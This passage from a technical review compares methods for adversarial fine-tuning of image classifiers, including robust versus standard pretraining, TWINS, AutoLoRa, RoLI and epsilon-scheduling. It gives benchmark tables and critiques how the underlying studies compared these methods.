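| Ordinary, from random weights | 96.0 / 0.0 | 81.0 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from random weights | 87.3 / 45.8 | 59.1 / 24.3 |
| Adversarial pretraining, then adversarial fine-tuning | 87.1 / 57.4 | 59.2 / 33.5 |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 and 9.2 points, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The gain did not depend on ImageNet containing the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. Removing 153 related classes from the pretraining data lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy by only about one point. A much stronger attack, with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts per image, lowered the pretrained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. That is still 7.1 points above the score of the network without pretraining against the weaker attack.

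These numbers compare robust pretraining with no pretraining, so they don't show how much it adds over standard pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues published no figures for a standard start, stating only that pretraining without an adversary does not provide substantial robustness. They also rule out pretraining against targeted attacks, and instead used untargeted ones, which raise the loss on the correct class. The 11.6 points therefore combine the benefit of a million extra photographs with the benefit of perturbing them.

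### TWINS and the value of a standard start

*TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used full-size images and included the missing comparison. Its robust backbone was a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet at 4/255. Liu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of both this and the standard backbone for 60 epochs with ten-step PGD at 8/255. They trained networks with random initial weights for 120 epochs to make up for the lack of pretraining. The table shows clean accuracy, and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255. CUB200 contains 200 species of bird and Stanford Dogs 120 breeds.

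| Starting weights | Caltech256 | CUB200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.0 / 31.8 | 12.4 / 3.7 | 7.3 / 3.6 |
| Standard pretraining | 64.7 / 39.9 | 53.3 / 19.7 | 42.0 / 13.3 |
| Robust pretraining | 75.9 / 48.4 | 65.7 / 26.6 | 60.1 / 19.8 |

Starting from the robust network gave 6.5 to 8.5 points more robust accuracy and 11 to 18 points more clean accuracy than starting from the standard one. But standard pretraining alone provided about half or more of the total gain in robust accuracy over random weights, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that robust pretraining is "indispensable to downstream robustness" is stronger than their results suggest. On the birds, standard pretraining added 16 points and robust pretraining added another seven. On the dogs, the gains were about ten and 6.5 points, and on Caltech256 they were roughly equal.

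This comparison used plain adversarial training, whereas TWINS is a method for getting more out of the robust backbone. The obvious way to do that is to penalise changes to the robust features, which had worked for Shafahi and colleagues under ordinary fine-tuning. Under adversarial fine-tuning, however, the penalty improved neither clean nor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and on Caltech256 it raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. Adding ImageNet images to the fine-tuning data had much the same result. Liu and colleagues suspect that both methods keep the network too close to its starting point to learn the new task well.

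TWINS preserves a smaller part of the robustly pretrained ResNet, the means and standard deviations in its batch normalisation layers. These layers subtract a mean from each feature and divide by a standard deviation, both normally computed from the current batch during training. TWINS trains two copies of the network that share all their weights. The adaptive copy normalises with the current batch as usual, while the frozen copy keeps using the means and standard deviations from robust pretraining. PGD attacks the adaptive copy, half of the perturbed images go through each copy, and a weighted sum of the two losses updates the shared weights. Only the adaptive copy is kept after training, so the finished model is no larger or slower.

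The old statistics do seem to matter. Clean and robust accuracy both fell when Liu and colleagues replaced them with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But on some datasets this version still beat plain adversarial training, which led them to a second explanation, about the size of the gradients. Ordinary batch normalisation cancels any change in the overall scale of a weight vector w, and as a result

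$$\|\nabla_{w}L\|=\frac{1}{\|w\|}\,\|\nabla_{u}L\|,\qquad u=\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Halving the weights leaves the layer's output unchanged but doubles the gradient. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, therefore inflates the gradients and their noise without finding a steeper direction. The frozen copy divides by a fixed number, so shrinking the weights doesn't inflate its gradients. TWINS moved away from the starting weights faster than plain adversarial training did and lost less robustness late in training. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell 2.9 points from its peak under plain adversarial training and 0.5 points under TWINS.

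TWINS improved the final models modestly, raising robust accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.2 points over plain adversarial training across five datasets. On two of them, Caltech256 and CUB200, it did slightly worse. In these experiments, the choice of backbone mattered several times as much as the choice between the two fine-tuning methods.

### AutoLoRa, and how the method changes the gap

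For a standard start, though, the fine-tuning method can matter a great deal. In TRADES-style fine-tuning, the same backbone learns from clean and perturbed images at once. *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) found that the gradients of the two parts of the loss were often close to perpendicular, so a step that helps one part does little for the other or even harms it.

Their method separates the two. Perturbed images go through the backbone as usual. Clean images go through the backbone plus a small LoRA correction, and the clean loss can update the correction but not the backbone. If f is the main network and f_L is the network with the correction, the loss for an image x with perturbed version x′ is

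$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(f_L(x),y)+(1-\lambda_1)\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x'),y)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),f_L(x)\big)$$

The last term pulls the backbone's prediction on the perturbed image towards the corrected network's prediction on the clean one, so the backbone still learns from clean images. The loss weights change automatically during training. If the corrected network classifies a fraction a of the clean training images correctly, λ₁ is 1 − a and λ₂ is 6a. As accuracy rises from 20% to 90%, λ₁ falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and λ₂ rises from 1.2 to 5.4, which shifts the emphasis of training from clean images to perturbed ones. A rule borrowed from AutoAttack's step-size schedule halves the learning rate when robust validation accuracy stops improving. The correction adds under 5% to the number of parameters, and developers discard it after training.

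With robust backbones, AutoLoRa beat TWINS by 0.3 to 3.0 points under AutoAttack on all six datasets that Xu and colleagues tried. They also varied the perturbation budget in pretraining while keeping it at 8/255 in fine-tuning. The next table gives a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, and on DTD, which has 2,760 training images of textures.

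| Fine-tuning method | CIFAR-100: standard start | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | DTD: standard start | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-style | 13.3 | 26.3 | 30.1 | 31.4 | 7.2 | 23.6 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| TWINS | 26.2 | 27.7 | 30.4 | 31.8 | 8.7 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 25.2 |
| AutoLoRa | 27.2 | 30.0 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 9.6 | 24.4 | 27.3 | 27.6 |

On CIFAR-100 with TRADES-style fine-tuning, the 4/255 backbone led the standard one by almost 17 points of robust accuracy. With TWINS the lead was only four points, because the standard backbone's robust accuracy nearly doubled. Most of the original gap therefore came from how badly TRADES-style fine-tuning worked with a standard backbone. On the texture dataset, no method helped the standard backbone catch up, and the gap stayed between 16 and 18 points. Ngnawé and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that AutoLoRa needs robust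 pretraining, which the texture results support better than the CIFAR-100 results do. The two datasets differ in both subject and size, so the experiment doesn't establish which of these caused the different results.

The texture results also show that weak adversarial pretraining can be enough. Pretraining with a budget of 1/255, far below the 8/255 used for fine-tuning and testing, raised robust accuracy after TRADES-style fine-tuning from 7.2% to 23.6%. Increasing the pretraining budget to 8/255 added less than two points.

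Two choices make these numbers less reliable. Xu and colleagues picked each model's best epoch by its robust accuracy on the test set, which inflates all the scores a little. For the two older methods, they reused settings that Liu and colleagues had tuned for robust backbones, and the standard start may have needed different ones.

### Updating only part of the network

All these comparisons update every weight. Hua and colleagues repeated the test with the five cheaper methods as well, on the same ViT-B/16 and Swin-B transformers that they used for ordinary fine-tuning. Both the standard and the robust backbones had seen only ImageNet-1k. Adversarial fine-tuning used seven-step PGD at 8/255. The results below give clean and robust accuracy, the latter under ten-step PGD at the same budget. On Caltech256 they were:

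| What the fine-tuning trains | ViT, standard start | ViT, robust start | Swin, standard start | Swin, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 52.8 / 25.9 | 71.0 / 36.7 | 62.7 / 34.8 | 77.4 / 49.1 |
| Adapters | 46.2 / 10.9 | 78.1 / 46.5 | 41.5 / 10.3 | 80.2 / 52.7 |
| LoRA | 1.0 / 1.1 | 75.2 / 45.2 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 77.0 / 50.3 |
| Biases | 41.1 / 16.1 | 77.1 / 47.2 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 79.5 / 52.4 |
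| Prompts | 36.9 / 9.9 | 75.5 / 46.8 | 45.2 / 18.4 | 79.7 / 53.1 |
| Final layer only | 53.8 / 0.5 | 79.4 / 48.2 | 25.9 / 0.6 | 81.8 / 54.5 |

On CIFAR-10 the standard start did much better:

| What the fine-tuning trains | ViT, standard start | ViT, robust start | Swin, standard start | Swin, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 87.9 / 50.5 | 89.3 / 51.6 | 87.5 / 51.8 | 93.0 / 59.1 |
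| Adapters | 64.2 / 29.1 | 88.2 / 52.6 | 70.3 / 32.8 | 90.2 / 55.7 |
| LoRA | 82.4 / 47.7 | 90.0 / 56.3 | 80.6 / 47.7 | 90.0 / 56.9 |
| Biases | 56.3 / 31.2 | 88.3 / 52.9 | 62.3 / 35.0 | 90.3 / 56.9 |
| Prompts | 68.6 / 31.4 | 88.6 / 54.3 | 66.9 / 35.1 | 90.2 / 57.4 |
| Final layer only | 53.0 / 0.2 | 84.4 / 35.8 | 42.1 / 1.6 | 84.2 / 37.3 |

The robust start did better in all 24 comparisons, but its lead varied widely. When the whole ViT was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the lead was only 1.2 points. With thousands of images per class and all the weights free to change, adversarial fine-tuning could make a standard backbone nearly as robust. On Caltech256, which has far fewer images per class, the lead was 11 points for the ViT and 14 for Swin.

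The parameter-efficient methods depended far more on the robust start. On Caltech256, none exceeded 20% robust accuracy from a standard backbone, but all reached at least 45% from a robust one. The clearest case is linear probing, which stayed under 2% on both datasets from a standard backbone, even though it was trained on perturbed images. This is expected from the margin argument for frozen backbones. Replacing the standard ViT with CLIP, which was pretrained on far more images, did not fix the problem.

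Not every low score has this explanation. From a standard start, LoRA scored about 1% or less on clean Caltech256 images. Random guessing among 257 classes would score 0.4%, so these models failed to learn the task. The same method reached over 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The failure could depend on the learning rate, but Hua and colleagues list the rates they selected for robust backbones and not for standard ones. LoRA's 50-point gap on Swin is therefore poor evidence about what a standard start can achieve.

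With a robust backbone, linear probing was the most robust method on Caltech256 and the least robust on CIFAR-10. Results from frozen backbones on CIFAR-10 also vary widely between studies. Hendrycks and colleagues reached 46.6% robust accuracy by adversarially training only the final layer, slightly more than their network trained from scratch. Liu and colleagues reached 12.5% with a frozen ResNet-50, though they also updated its normalisation statistics. Hendrycks and colleagues had pretrained their backbone on ImageNet images at CIFAR's resolution, which probably explains much of its advantage.

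### Inherited robustness and trained robustness

Hua and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning from the same robust backbone to find out where the robustness comes from. They attribute the robustness that remains after ordinary fine-tuning to pretraining, and the rest to adversarial fine-tuning. By this measure, pretraining accounts for 47.1 of the 54.5 points of robustness for Swin on Caltech256 with linear probing, but only 0.2 of the 49.1 points with full fine-tuning.

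The same adversarial fine-tuning reached only 34.8% from a standard Swin, so the robust backbone added 14 points, even though almost none of its robustness survived ordinary fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning penalises fragile features, which favours keeping robust ones that ordinary fine-tuning would overwrite. The amount of robustness that survives ordinary fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much a robust start will help adversarial fine-tuning.

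### Robust Linear Initialization

To get the benefits of both linear probing and further fine-tuning, Hua and colleagues combined them in a method they call Robust Linear Initialization, or RoLI:

1. Take a robust backbone and attach a new final layer with random weights.
2. Freeze the backbone and train the final layer on perturbed downstream images.
3. Keep that layer and add any new modules the chosen method needs, such as adapters or LoRA matrices, with weights that make their initial output zero. The network then starts the next stage with exactly the predictions it had after linear probing.
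4. Run adversarial fine-tuning, updating all the weights or only the ones the method trains.

RoLI is the adversarial counterpart of the two-stage method that Nern and colleagues tried on clean images, and it often works with a lower learning rate in the last step. Prompt tuning is an exception that Hua and colleagues did not combine with RoLI, because added prompts change the attention calculation even when they are all zeros.

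They tested RoLI with the robust Swin-B on five datasets. The table shows robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, followed by the two averages.

| Final layer starts from | Fine-tuning trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 | Dogs | Mean robust | Mean clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | All weights | 59.1 | 35.6 | 49.1 | 31.6 | 24.8 | 40.0 | 76.3 |
| Random weights | Adapters | 55.7 | 34.7 | 52.7 | 26.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 77.9 |
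| Random weights | LoRA | 56.9 | 34.8 | 50.3 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 42.2 | 77.7 |
| Random weights | Biases | 56.9 | 36.7 | 52.4 | 29.9 | 42.8 | 43.7 | 79.1 |
| Random weights | Prompts | 57.4 | 35.6 | 53.1 | 26.5 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 78.1 |
| Random weights | Final layer only | 37.3 | 25.5 | 54.5 | 24.6 | 45.5 | 37.5 | 79.0 |
| RoLI | All weights | 60.9 | 37.4 | 55.4 | 32.0 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 84.0 |
| RoLI | Adapters | 55.7 | 34.3 | 54.3 | 25.2 | 47.1 | 43.3 | 80.0 |
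| RoLI | LoRA | 58.6 | 35.2 | 54.5 | 26.8 | 46.8 | 44.4 | 81.4 |
| RoLI | Biases | 58.4 | 35.2 | 54.5 | 25.7 | 47.3 | 44.2 | 81.1 |

RoLI helped full fine-tuning most, raising average robust accuracy from 40.04% to 46.25%. Across the four methods that Hua and colleagues combined with RoLI, the average gain was 3.88 points in clean accuracy and 2.44 in robust accuracy. (One table caption in their paper swaps these two figures.) On CUB200, however, RoLI lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points for adapters, LoRA and bias tuning, although clean accuracy rose.

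Stanford Dogs accounts for two thirds of the improvement in full fine-tuning. Its robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 45.6%, while the other four datasets gained an average of 2.6 points. But the linear probe alone had already reached 45.5% on Stanford Dogs. Clean accuracy was 91.55% both before and after full fine-tuning, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 also stayed the same, at 30.9%.

The second stage therefore did almost nothing on this dataset, and a developer could have stopped after the linear probe. The 21-point gain mostly reflects the harm full fine-tuning does when it starts from a random final layer. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so the frozen features already suited the task. More robustness was still possible, since LoRA with RoLI reached 38.4% under the same AutoAttack test. Full fine-tuning from the probe may have stayed very close to it, because that run used one-tenth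 the learning rate of the randomly initialized run and kept the epoch with the best validation score.

Part of RoLI's benefit also comes from starting with a trained final layer, even one trained without adversarial examples. When Hua and colleagues trained the layer on clean images instead, full fine-tuning on Caltech256 reached 52.9%, compared with 49.1% from random weights and 55.4% with RoLI. This is also much faster than RoLI, which needs two rounds of adversarial training. A faster attack could shorten that training. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that fine-tuning with the single-step fast gradient sign method took a quarter as long as with PGD and lost an average of only 0.4 points of robust accuracy at 4/255 and 1.4 points at 8/255.

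Hua and colleagues present RoLI as an advance on TWINS and AutoLoRa, whose average robust accuracies on these datasets were 36.4% and 39.3%. But those two results come from a ResNet-50, and plain full fine-tuning of the robust Swin already gave 40.0%. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from RoLI and how much from the newer architecture.

### What these studies left untested

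The case for robust pretraining rested on very few networks. The four studies used two transformers and residual networks of four sizes. Only Hua and colleagues compared standard and robust transformers, and they did so on two datasets. Their standard and robust weights also came from different developers, whose training recipes may have differed in more than the perturbations. The finding for frozen backbones has since been supported more widely. In the linear-probing ranking of *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, four robust backbones, each trained once with each of two adversarial losses, take the first eight places.

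In the other two comparisons, the standard start was also tuned less than the robust one. Liu and colleagues searched the same learning rates and weight decays for every start, so the robust start's lead of 6.5 to 8.5 points in their results is more trustworthy than the larger gaps in the other two. However, that lead is for a single architecture and was measured with PGD, not AutoAttack.

Finally, the fine-tuning runs used the full 8/255 budget throughout. That is only twice the budget used to pretrain a robust backbone at 4/255. A standard backbone was never trained on adversarially perturbed images, and it faces the strongest attack while its final layer is still random. None of the four studies started with weaker attacks and raised the budget gradually, as Ngnawé and colleagues later did.

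## Why does adversarial fine-tuning from a standard backbone fail, and can it be repaired?

When adversarial fine-tuning uses the full perturbation budget from the first epoch, a network that starts from a standard backbone can spend half its training learning little about the new task. Ngnawé and colleagues found that starting on clean images and gradually raising the budget restores most of the lost clean accuracy. It also recovers robust accuracy where fixed-budget training had collapsed, but generally not to the level that a robust backbone reaches.

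### Late learning at a fixed budget

The experiments fine-tuned all the weights for 50 epochs on Caltech256, CUB200, Stanford Dogs, Stanford Cars (196 car models) and FGVC-Aircraft (100 aircraft variants). The APGD attack ran for seven steps per image in training and ten in testing. In the baseline runs, the perturbation budget stayed at its target value throughout.

Even weak attacks during fine-tuning lower clean accuracy. With Swin-B and ViT-B/16 backbones, a perturbation budget of 1/255 lowered it by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and 4/255 lowered it by at least 10%. Ngnawé and colleagues call this suboptimal transfer. Its severity depends heavily on the task. At 4/255, Swin reached 80.0% clean accuracy on Caltech256, which contains very different kinds of object, but only 7.7% on Aircraft, where the classes look alike. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes,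 the same procedure gave 97.2% clean and 85.1% robust accuracy.

The validation curves show that the failing networks start learning late. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rises from the first epoch. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the delay as the first epoch at which clean validation accuracy exceeds 5%. For Swin at a budget of 4/255, this happened around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Larger budgets lengthened the delay.

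A network that starts learning late misses the epochs with the highest learning rates, because the rate falls along a cosine curve during training. If the rate reaches zero at epoch 50 and we ignore the brief warm-up at the start, a network that begins to learn at epoch 10 still has 61% of the sum of the learning rates over all updates ahead of it. The remaining share is only 18% at epoch 25 and about 10% at epoch 30.

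The length of the delay correlated above 0.9 with the accuracy lost. This doesn't prove that the delay causes the loss, because a larger budget makes the task harder at every epoch and could produce both. Some runs also never reached 5% accuracy, so they have both the longest possible delay and a final accuracy below 5%. Including them automatically raises the correlation.

### Do the two losses conflict?

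Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that, near a standard backbone, the changes to the weights that reduce the clean loss differ from those that reduce the adversarial loss. A model with a single feature x shows how this can happen. Let x be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let the model's score be wx, with the weight w at or above zero. An attacker who can move x by ε leaves the logistic loss

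$$L(w)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-(1-\varepsilon)w}\big),\qquad L'(0)=-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}$$

With no attack, the slope at w = 0 is −0.5, so training increases w and the model learns to use the feature. With ε = 0.6 the slope is −0.2, so the model still learns, but more slowly. With ε = 1.2 the attacker can reverse the feature, so relying on it does more harm than good. The slope is then +0.1, and training drives w back to zero, where the model gives both classes the same probability for every input.

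In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), Liu, Salzmann and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear classifiers, showing that above some budget the best solution is a constant classifier. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but they found similar behaviour in experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10. When they trained from random weights with a large budget, the early gradients were small and the weights stayed near their starting values.

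A standard backbone plausibly puts the new final layer in the same position. Attacks can reverse most of the backbone's features, so the layer gains little from using them until training has built better ones. The loss curves for Swin on Cars at 4/255 fit this explanation. During the first 20 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning at a fixed budget, the adversarial loss hardly fell and the clean loss stayed almost equal to it, as it would if the network gave nearly the same answer to every image. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the clean loss and increased the adversarial loss.

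These curves are indirect evidence because they track losses, not gradients. Ngnawé and colleagues cite gradient measurements by Xu and colleagues, who used robustly pretrained ResNets and a TRADES-style loss. The gradients of that loss's two terms can partly cancel in each update. Ngnawé and colleagues instead used classic adversarial training, whose loss has no clean term, so a conflict there can only mean that updates that reduce the adversarial loss barely improve clean accuracy.

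There is somewhat better evidence that the conflict grows with the budget. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, define it as

$$\mu=\|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,\big(1-\cos(g_c,g_a)\big)$$

where g_c and g_a are the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses. They prove an upper limit on μ that grows with the square of the budget, so going from 4/255 to 8/255 quadruples it. A limit says nothing about how close real training comes to it, but in a logistic regression on two kinds of handwritten digit, μ did grow almost quadratically. They also measured a conflict in ResNets trained on CIFAR. Because μ multiplies the angle by the size of both gradients, however, it can grow without the directions moving further apart. These experiments also trained networks from scratch.

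The conflict may not exist from the first step. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked seven ordinary fine-tuning methods and found that early updates improved both accuracy and robustness, but robustness later fell while accuracy was still rising. So opposing gradients remain a conjectured cause of the delay, though there is good evidence that the delay exists and grows with the budget. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether other factors contribute to the lost accuracy.

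### Raising the budget gradually

Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, changes only the budget used in training. At epoch t the budget is a fraction α(t) of the target:

$$\varepsilon(t)=\alpha(t)\,\varepsilon_{\text{target}},\qquad
\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the network trains on clean images first, then faces steadily stronger attacks, and trains at full strength for the last 13 epochs. For a target of 4/255:

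- at epoch 5, the budget is 0
- at epoch 20, the fraction is (20 − 12)/(37 − 12) = 0.32, so the budget is 1.28/255
- at epoch 40, the budget is the full 4/255.

Ngnawé and colleagues took both values from Swin on Aircraft, their worst case, and used them for every backbone and dataset. In that case, ordinary fine-tuning reached 90% of its final validation accuracy by epoch 11, and fixed-budget runs began to learn at around epoch 37 on average. The schedule also takes less compute than fixed-budget training, because skipping the seven attack steps for 12 epochs saves about a fifth of the forward-and-backward passes.

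The order of the budgets matters, not just their average. Over 50 epochs, the scheduled budget averages half the target, as does a budget drawn at random between zero and the target at each epoch. On Aircraft at 4/255, Swin reached 73.8% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy with the schedule, but only 30.1% and 7.9% with random budgets. On Caltech256, where late learning is a smaller problem, the two methods came within two points of each other.

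The next table shows how other values of T₁ and T₂ worked for Swin on Cars at 4/255, in per cent.

| T₁ | T₂ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed budget) | 60.2 | 31.9 |
| 0 | 12 | 67.7 | 40.2 |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2 | 29.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 | 48.6 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0 | 47.3 |
| 12 | 37 (default) | 84.7 | 43.2 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8 | 35.8 |
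| 25 | 50 | 84.3 | 24.8 |

A clean phase alone doesn't solve the problem. When the perturbation budget jumped from zero to 4/255 at epoch 12, the network lost its learned ability to recognise cars and never recovered. A randomly initialised final layer therefore can't fully explain the failure, because by epoch 12 that layer had already been trained. When the jump came at epoch 5, the network recovered and ended up about as good as with a fixed budget. Raising the budget gradually helped a lot even without a clean phase.

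With T₁ = 5 and T₂ = 25, robust accuracy was 5.4 points higher than with the default values and clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower. One likely reason for the default's lower robustness is that it reaches the full budget late, when the low learning rate limits how much the network can change. On the same cosine curve as before, about 3% of the total learning rate is left when the default schedule reaches the full budget at epoch 37, compared with 18% at epoch 25. An automatic version, which starts raising the budget once validation accuracy levels off and continues until the last epoch, was less robust than the default in all 12 comparisons.

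Gradual budgets had already been used in training from scratch, but they made much less difference there. When Liu, Salzmann and colleagues increased the budget linearly for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 45.0% to 46.5% and clean accuracy hardly changed. A strong attack in the first epochs does more harm to a pretrained backbone, because it can destroy features that are already useful.

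### Expected robustness

The schedule often trades robustness at the full budget for accuracy at smaller ones, and expected robustness takes both into account. As a formula, this average over all budgets up to the target is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon}\mathrm{Acc}_{e}\,de$$

Ngnawé and colleagues estimate it by attacking in steps of 1/255. If a₀ is the clean accuracy and a₁ to a₄ are the accuracies at 1/255 to 4/255, the estimate for a 4/255 target is

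$$\tfrac14\Big(\tfrac{a_0}{2}+a_1+a_2+a_3+\tfrac{a_4}{2}\Big)$$

On Stanford Dogs at 4/255, a standard ConvNeXt-B had 68.9% clean and 31.6% robust accuracy with a fixed budget, and 78.4% and 26.3% with the schedule. The schedule raised expected robustness from 50.6% to 53.2% but lowered robust accuracy at the target by more than five points. Expected robustness is an average that treats every perturbation size as equally likely. An attacker who can use the full budget has no reason to use less, so accuracy at the target is the better guide against that attacker.

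### How much of the gap closes

The robust backbones in these experiments come from ARES, the project behind *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models. For ConvNeXt-B at 4/255, clean and then robust accuracy were:

| Dataset | Standard start, fixed budget | Standard start, scheduled | Robust start, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
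| Aircraft | 7.6 / 4.5 | 78.4 / 38.0 | 78.3 / 62.0 |
| Caltech256 | 83.3 / 61.5 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 85.2 / 67.1 |
| Cars | 69.6 / 43.2 | 88.9 / 57.7 | 86.1 / 68.4 |

With the schedule, the standard backbone matched the robust one's clean accuracy on Aircraft and beat it on Cars and Caltech256. The gap in robust accuracy shrank from 57 to 24 points on Aircraft and from 25 to 11 on Cars. It stayed at about six points on Caltech256, where the fixed budget had already worked fairly well. In expected robustness, the standard backbone matched the robust one on Caltech256 (77.2% and 77.0%) and was three points behind on Cars.

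However, this comparison favors the standard backbone, because the standard ConvNeXt-B was pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k, while the robust one was pretrained only on ImageNet-1k. The ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 pairs are better matched, since both backbones in each pair used only ImageNet-1k. Both Swin-B backbones are listed as using ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k.

| Backbone and dataset | Standard start, fixed budget | Standard start, scheduled | Robust start, fixed budget |
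|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Aircraft | 8.4 / 2.9 | 53.1 / 11.1 | 63.1 / 41.8 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | 67.5 / 40.0 | 76.6 / 34.7 | 71.3 / 48.8 |
| ViT-B/16, Aircraft | 6.4 / 2.8 | 58.6 / 13.2 | 63.0 / 43.3 |
| ViT-B/16, Caltech256 | 68.1 / 41.6 | 78.7 / 41.7 | 78.7 / 57.7 |
| Swin-B, Aircraft | 7.7 / 4.8 | 73.8 / 32.0 | 74.0 / 56.5 |

On Cars, the standard ResNet-50 and ViT reached 19.3% and 19.1% robust accuracy with scheduling, compared with 45.8% and 49.3% for their robust counterparts. Across the three datasets, these two standard backbones trailed by 14 to 31 points after scheduling, while ConvNeXt trailed by 6 to 24. The extra images may partly explain ConvNeXt's smaller gap, but it is also a stronger architecture, and the experiments can't separate the two effects.

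Scheduling helps a robust backbone much less, because it already withstands strong attacks at the start of fine-tuning. On Caltech256 at 4/255, scheduling raised the robust ConvNeXt's clean accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered its robust accuracy by only 0.2. On Aircraft, it raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered robust accuracy by 12.3. Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that scheduling still improves expected robustness overall, but for this backbone on Aircraft at 8/255, expected robustness fell from 62.2% to 57.1%.

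If both ConvNeXt backbones follow the schedule, the robust one leads by only 5 to 12 points at 4/255. The comparison is fair in that both use the same recipe, but the schedule makes the robust backbone perform worse than it could. A developer who has a robust backbone and cares most about robustness at the full budget would do better to keep the budget fixed during fine-tuning.

### Where scheduling helps and where it doesn't

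Averaged over all five datasets, the standard supervised backbones did as follows.

| Backbone | 4/255, fixed | 4/255, scheduled | 8/255, fixed | 8/255, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 37.3 / 17.0 | 67.8 / 20.1 | 22.9 / 8.8 | 55.6 / 10.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 37.3 / 16.9 | 71.0 / 22.7 | 15.6 / 5.8 | 63.9 / 11.6 |
| Swin-B | 56.4 / 32.1 | 79.8 / 39.5 | 35.6 / 14.2 | 72.6 / 22.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.1 / 37.6 | 84.1 / 45.7 | 19.8 / 9.6 | 79.0 / 28.1 |

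Including two CLIP backbones, which gained even more from the schedule, there were 30 pairs of backbone and dataset at each budget. The schedule raised clean accuracy and expected robustness in every pair at both budgets. At 4/255, however, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 20 pairs with supervised backbones, including all four on Stanford Dogs, and in none of the CLIP pairs. The schedule always gave higher robust accuracy on Aircraft and Cars, where fixed-budget training had done worst. The averages therefore combine large gains on some datasets with small losses on others.

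At 8/255, fixed-budget training nearly always failed outside Caltech256, and scheduling gave higher robust accuracy in 27 of the 30 pairs. (Ngnawé and colleagues count 28, but in one of the three exceptions the difference is 0.03 points.) The repaired models are accurate on clean images but not very robust. The scheduled ResNet-50 classified 55.6% of clean images correctly on average and only 10.5% under attack. Scheduling raised ConvNeXt's clean accuracy on CUB200 from 5.0% to 80.7%, but its robust accuracy reached only 24.3%.

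All these robust accuracies come from ten-step APGD. AutoAttack takes at least four hours per model, and Ngnawé and colleagues ran it only for the standard Swin on Aircraft and Cars. It lowered the scheduled models' robust accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points, for example from 43.2% to 42.0% on Cars at 4/255, so a weak attack does not explain the gains from scheduling on Swin. They did not run this check on the other standard backbones or on any of the robust ones.

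### How bad is a fixed budget really?

The size of the improvement depends on how badly the fixed-budget runs did. The earlier TWINS experiments also fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 with plain adversarial training at a fixed budget of 8/255, for 60 epochs, and got much better results on all three datasets that the two studies share.

| Dataset | TWINS study, fixed budget | Ngnawé and colleagues, fixed budget | Ngnawé and colleagues, scheduled |
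|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 64.7 / 39.9 | 53.6 / 26.8 | 67.6 / 23.0 |
| CUB200 | 53.3 / 19.7 | 30.9 / 8.3 | 59.5 / 8.7 |
| Stanford Dogs | 42.0 / 13.3 | 27.1 / 7.0 | 50.9 / 6.9 |

The older fixed-budget runs were 6 to 17 points more robust than even the newer scheduled ones. The TWINS study tested with ten-step PGD, which is somewhat weaker than APGD, but the choice of attack can't explain why its clean accuracy was 11 to 22 points higher than in the newer fixed-budget runs. The two studies may also have used different standard weights, since several versions of ResNet-50 are available.

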